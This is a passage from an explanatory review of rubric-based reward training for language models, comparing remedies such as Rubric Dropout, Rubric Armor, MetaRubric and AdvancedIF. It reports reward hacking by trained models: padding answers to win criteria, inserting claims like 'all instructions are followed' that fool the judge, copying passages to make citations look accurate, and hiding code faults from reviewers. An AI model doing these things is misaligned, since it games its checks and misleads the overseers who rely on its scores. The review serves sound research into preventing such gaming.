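| How the reward was calculated | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
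|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Adding the criterion to the weighted sum helped almost as much as grouping the original criteria (34.2 against 34.9), and combining it with either of the better methods helped more than the criterion or the method alone. This evidence supports both explanations. It contradicts the claim that the criteria are not to blame, because adding one improved the result without changing the arithmetic.

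The added criterion had advantages an ordinary missing item would lack. It nearly duplicated the physicians' criteria used in the test, and it carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight. It also responded mainly to padding. Before training, the judge marked it unmet in 54.0% of answers. That share rose to 81.7% when the researchers added terms from the rubric, but only to 57.1% when they deleted the key sentence.

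Lv and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion. When they wrote the links between criteria into the criteria themselves and kept the weighted sum, the average score on three tests rose from 66.5 to 70.2. Keeping the original wording and replacing the weighted sum with GEAR raised it to 73.3, so the rewording gained a little over half as much as the new arithmetic.

The ProRubric researchers attribute much of the remaining loss to points still being added across groups. But the version with a single group has no other groups to add points across, and its appropriateness was 36.9, still 17 points below the untrained model. That version may have learned less effectively because, in about two-thirds of the sets of answers it compared, every answer received the same reward. The judge may also be partly responsible. Doubao-lite passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on 27.5% of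 the physicians' criteria before training and on about 45% after training with the weighted sum. This suggests that the model learned to write answers that judges like the one used in training pass too easily.

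## Ways to make empty compliance harder

Some remedies change how verdicts become a score, by grouping criteria, scoring the whole list at once or adjusting for length. Others change the criteria, the judge, or the tests that developers run after training. Researchers report gains from most of these remedies, but they usually measured the gains with a language model, often using another rubric. A remedy can therefore look successful when it has only changed the problem into a form that this model doesn't detect.

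### Dropping criteria at random

A model trained on a fixed rubric can learn one habit, such as opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, and earn the point for good organization on every prompt. *Rubric Dropout* proposes a way to make such habits earn points less reliably. At each training step, a program removes a random share of each rubric's criteria, keeps at least three, and computes the weighted sum from those. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same shortened list because GRPO compares them with each other. The list changes the next time the prompt comes up, and the method needs no extra calls to the judge.

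Suppose two answers are each 4 points ahead of their group's average. One owes its lead to a single criterion, and the other is 1 point ahead on each of four. If every criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, the first answer's lead is 4 points half the time and zero the other half. The second answer's lead is between 1 and 3 points seven times out of eight. Both leads average 2 points, but the first varies more:

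$$\text{Var} = f(1-f)\sum_k a_k^2$$

Here $f$ is the chance of dropping a criterion and $a_k$ is the lead from criterion $k$. The variance is 4 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Noisy rewards slow learning, so dropout should slow the learning of a trick that satisfies one criterion more than it slows the learning of a broad improvement. The researchers offer this as intuition, not as an established explanation. By the same reasoning, dropout would slow a model's learning of a single vital criterion, such as sending a man with chest pain to hospital.

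The researchers measured the effect with two judges. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward during training. Every 20 steps, both it and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, graded answers to prompts from HealthBench Hard or ResearchQA. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical model's score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%.

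The answers themselves suggest a real decline. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. A stronger judge that was always too harsh would lower the whole curve without bending it downwards, though the curve could still bend if Claude penalized the style that training produced.

The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

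| Model size | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 50% dropout | Science, no dropout | Science, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

For the largest model, dropout raised the score by about 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The science score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and still fell 16.4 points with it. The peaks in medicine were almost the same (31.2 and 31.5), so a developer who stopped the ordinary run near step 240 would have done at least as well as one who let the dropout run continue. Dropout is most useful to developers who can't afford a stronger judge to determine when to stop. It also has a limit, since dropping 60% of the criteria lowered the medical score by half a point.

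Dropout works less well when several criteria in a rubric check the same thing. One medical rubric in the training set, about a common elbow injury in small children, has several criteria that restate the usual age range. If each of two duplicate criteria has a 50% chance of being dropped, at least one remains 75% of the time. The researchers also tried block dropout, which removes similar criteria together. It beat ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points.

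The largest of those gains is doubtful. It comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical model, the only setting that the researchers ran twice with each kind of dropout. In the other pair of runs, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout. The two ordinary dropout runs scored 26.2 and 23.1, and the second is no better than training without dropout. Most of the smaller differences could therefore be due to chance, although the 7-point gain in science is more than twice the gap between those two runs. A stronger model gave all these scores, using rubrics that were not used in training, and no people compared the answers.

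### Rewriting the criteria during training

Dropout doesn't change the wording of the criteria or supply any that the author forgot. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) add criteria during training. For each prompt, a language model compares answers from the model in training with answers from an earlier version of that model, and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria. Eight pairs of answers per prompt yield about eight criteria, which the researchers add to the human-written list before the next update.

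In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion requires the answer to mention limewater turning milky. An answer that meets this criterion but adds an irrelevant fact about acidic conditions scores the same as one without that fact. Comparing the two answers could lead to a new criterion that penalizes irrelevant detail.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on AlpacaEval. The second column corrects for the AI judge's preference for long answers.

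| Training | Win rate | Win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human-written rubrics plus new criteria | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The new criteria helped on both measures. But the total gain from training fell from 25 points to about 2 after correcting for length, so most of it came from the judge's preference for longer answers. On the GPQA-Diamond exam, adding criteria raised the score from 36.2% to 38.1%. The model also scored slightly higher on human-written criteria it had not trained on, as graded by a language model. The evidence comes from rubrics, AI judges and answer keys, not from people comparing answers.

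The instructions require the model that writes the criteria to base each criterion on one of the two answers, not on its own knowledge. This keeps the criteria concrete but limits what they can correct. If neither answer tells the man with chest pain to call an ambulance, comparing them won't reveal that the advice is missing.

One way to make empty compliance harder is to give the criteria writer outside information, as Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) did in *DR Tulu*. They trained a model to search the web and write research reports. Before training, a language model used search results to write criteria for each question, and these stayed in place throughout. During training, it added criteria that rewarded new strengths or penalized new tricks, such as copying passages word for word to make citations look accurate. To keep the list short, the researchers removed any added criterion on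 which every report scored the same, and of the rest kept only those on which scores varied most.

A criterion can produce varied scores without being important. *Rubric Dropout* tested a related method that gave more weight to criteria with varied scores, and the method's medical score was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. Shao and colleagues also wrote new criteria, so their result doesn't directly conflict with this one.

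Without the evolving criteria, the average score on three tests was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. Language models graded those tests using rubrics that people had written or checked. A higher training reward did not always bring a higher test score. The method requires extra model calls throughout training, but the criteria writer and judge don't have to be especially strong. Training still raised the average score by 4.4 points when Qwen3-8B, the model the researchers started from, did both jobs, compared with 5.7 points when GPT models did them.

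### Separating excellent answers from good ones

A rubric can also stop helping because the better answers all get full marks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that mistakes among the best answers matter most. In the standard theory of this kind of training, the ideal trained model gives answer $y$ a probability of

$$\pi_r(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability before training, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a reward of 0.9 multiplies an answer's probability by about 8,100 before rescaling, and a reward of 0.5 by about 150. Confusing two bad answers hardly changes the result, but a mediocre answer with a top reward can crowd out better ones.

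The researchers collected answers from strong models and scored them with an initial rubric. They then showed the top two answers to GPT-4.1 and asked it to refine the criteria to distinguish between them. In a case about a patient with serious symptoms, two excellent answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Repeating this with several varied pairs worked best.

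A small model trained on the refined medical rubrics gave better answers than Qwen3-8B 34.4% of the time, compared with 21.7% when trained on the initial rubrics. GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the answers, so the result partly measures how well the model had learned GPT-4.1's preferences. The researchers used the same model for both tasks to keep disagreements between judges out of the experiment. On HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, the score rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

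During longer training, scores under the initial rubrics peaked early and then fell quickly. Scores under the refined rubrics held up much longer but eventually fell too. The refined rubrics were designed to distinguish between strong answers, but they still matched GPT-4.1's preference only 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors. A detail that separates two excellent answers may also be one that few users need.

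### Attacking the criteria before training

A rubric's author can look for loopholes before the model in training finds them. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model tests a rubric by writing an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault. For a question about the capital of France, such an answer might name Paris and then place it in Asia. A judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a second model confirms that the fault is real and serious. Another model then repairs the rubric. The repair is accepted only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process ends after seven rounds, or sooner if three in a row produce no accepted repair.

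The researchers first tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, with one answer in each pair already labelled as better. Rubrics written directly from the prompt picked the better answer 70.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the method in *Chasing the Tail* and 77.1% for attack and repair. When the attacker only described possible faults, without writing a bad answer, accuracy was 71.7%. A concrete bad answer lets the other models check whether the fault is real.

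The repairs mostly improved existing criteria rather than adding new ones. On one group of tests, the average list grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria. Lists written by models may often be worded too loosely. When people revised such lists for *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer AI agents, they generally made the criteria stricter.

The researchers then trained three small models on the repaired rubrics and had GPT-4.1 judge their answers, with no human judges. These models had the best scores in 13 of 15 comparisons, but some of the gains were slight. For Qwen3-4B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 42.4% with repaired rubrics and 41.7% with unrepaired ones.

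The attacker looks only for bad answers with full marks, so it would miss the informative answer to the man with chest pain, which scores only 0.75. The method finds missing or vague criteria, but not cases where easy points make up for missing a vital criterion. Each rubric also needs several rounds of model calls, though only once, before training. If the second model wrongly treats a harmless feature as a serious fault, the repair puts that mistake into the reward.

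### Paying only for what the answer contains

Even a well-written criterion fails if the judge credits it without evidence. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything that satisfied it, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. This is stronger evidence of false credit than a disagreement between judges, because the deletion was meant to remove any basis for credit, although GPT-5.5 may have left something behind in some answers.

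One proposed remedy is to have the judge give three separate scores for each criterion, based on whether the answer satisfies the criterion, contains the required information or action, and is supported by the evidence. Only the lowest score counts. For example, an answer that gives the wrong sample size for a study contains the kind of information required but doesn't satisfy the criterion. For tasks with open-ended answers, a small separate model also tries to answer multiple-choice questions using only what the trained model wrote, so vague reassurance won't help it find the right option.

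The researchers also pair each training prompt with a version that changes one fact, such as the patient's age. Between stages of training, they give more weight to types of criteria that the model often fails, within limits that stop a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one. A language model may reword unclear criteria, but the new wording must keep the original requirement and bring the grading of held-out answers closer to a reference panel's.

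On PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions with known answers, MetaRubric outperformed ordinary GRPO with all three models that the researchers trained on it. Other versions of the training algorithm produced most of the same gain without changing the rubric.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-e2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 72.4% | 70.0% | 51.6% |
| Dr. GRPO, a revised algorithm | 76.6% | 76.4% | 70.8% |
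| MetaRubric | 78.4% | 76.8% | 72.0% |

The researchers ran each setting once, so leads of one or two points over Dr. GRPO may be due to chance. GPT-5.5 graded their other tests, and removing the evidence checks lowered the scores on two of them by 1.2 and 2.6 points.

The final rubric was not much use by itself. When the researchers retrained Qwen3-4B from the start with it, the model scored 9.0 for accuracy on HealthBench Hard, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with the original rubric. They suggest that the criteria had adapted to the mistakes the model was making late in training. A developer therefore can't run the process once and reuse the resulting rubric.

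### Training the judge and banning known tricks

Training the judge on people's verdicts can also reduce false credit. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had annotators decide whether an answer met each criterion and explain why. The researchers used about 19,000 prompts to train a judge from Llama 4 Maverick. Its agreement with people on new answers rose from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect.

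Early in the researchers' experiments, the model being trained began adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge accepted these claims. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric, which required the answer to contain no such self-assessment and to end with a complete sentence. They write that this solved the problem, but they checked only by reading examples. The criteria also don't address tricks that nobody has noticed yet.

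With the trained judge and the new criteria, the model's score on the researchers' own test of instruction-following rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. People wrote that test's rubrics, and o3-mini graded the answers. o3-mini's agreement with people was 0.723, no better than the training judge's, so the two judges may have shared some mistakes. On IFEval, where programs check the answers, the score hardly changed (89.9% to 90.0%), but it had little room to rise.

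A penalty for self-praise may not be enough in a weighted sum, because an answer can lose that point and gain several others by fooling the judge. According to Rezaei et al., Huang et al. saw the same kind of self-praise in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025). Huang et al. used veto rules, which act as gates. He et al. went further and made every criterion a veto, giving a reward of 1 only if an answer met them all.

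This all-or-nothing reward produced an average score of 58.1%, compared with 53.6% for a reward based on the share of criteria met. The comparison favours the all-or-nothing reward, because the test also passes an answer only if it meets every criterion. The fractional reward did better on one of the test's three parts, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation (64.4% against 56.4%). An all-or-nothing reward also makes each of the judge's mistakes more harmful, as happened in Lv and colleagues' strict version of GEAR.

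### Checking the result without the list

All these remedies still train the model on a list. An audit is more informative if it uses something that played no part in the reward. The easiest option is for the developer to hold out some criteria for testing. In the ProRubric study, physicians' criteria on critical behaviours exposed answers that had become less appropriate while the ordinary score rose. Held-out criteria are less informative if the same author also writes the training criteria, because both lists will probably omit the same things. The model also can't learn from any important criteria that are held out.

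Held-out criteria lose their value if they become part of the reward, because the model can then learn to satisfy them as it did the original criteria. They can also lose value more slowly if developers test dozens of versions of the model and always keep the one with the best held-out score. Writing a new list for each major decision would help, but it takes work.

Experts can instead compare finished work without a checklist. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) took tasks from 44 occupations, based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Other professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They could object to a fault that no criterion covered, such as a spreadsheet that was correct but useless to a client. However, human comparison is slow and expensive.

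If experts' choices became the reward, a model could learn to produce work that looks expert. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* often preferred longer documents, so a model trained on their choices would probably write longer ones. Patwardhan and colleagues also offer a much cheaper automated grader, but training on its grades would bring back the problem of a model judge with weaknesses to exploit.

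Some work can be graded against a practical decision. FrontierCode 2.0, a test that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes to software on whether the project's maintainer would merge them. Even if code passes every automatic check, a maintainer might reject it because it is hard to read, duplicates something the project already has, or solves a problem nobody wanted solved.

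Real maintainers have little time, and a language model that predicts their decisions can make mistakes. A model rewarded for approval could favour small, safe changes, describe them persuasively, or write code whose faults are hard to spot in a quick review. Some faults appear only months after a merge, when another change depends on the code. Waiting to see whether the software keeps working would test quality better, but the results would come too late to guide most training.
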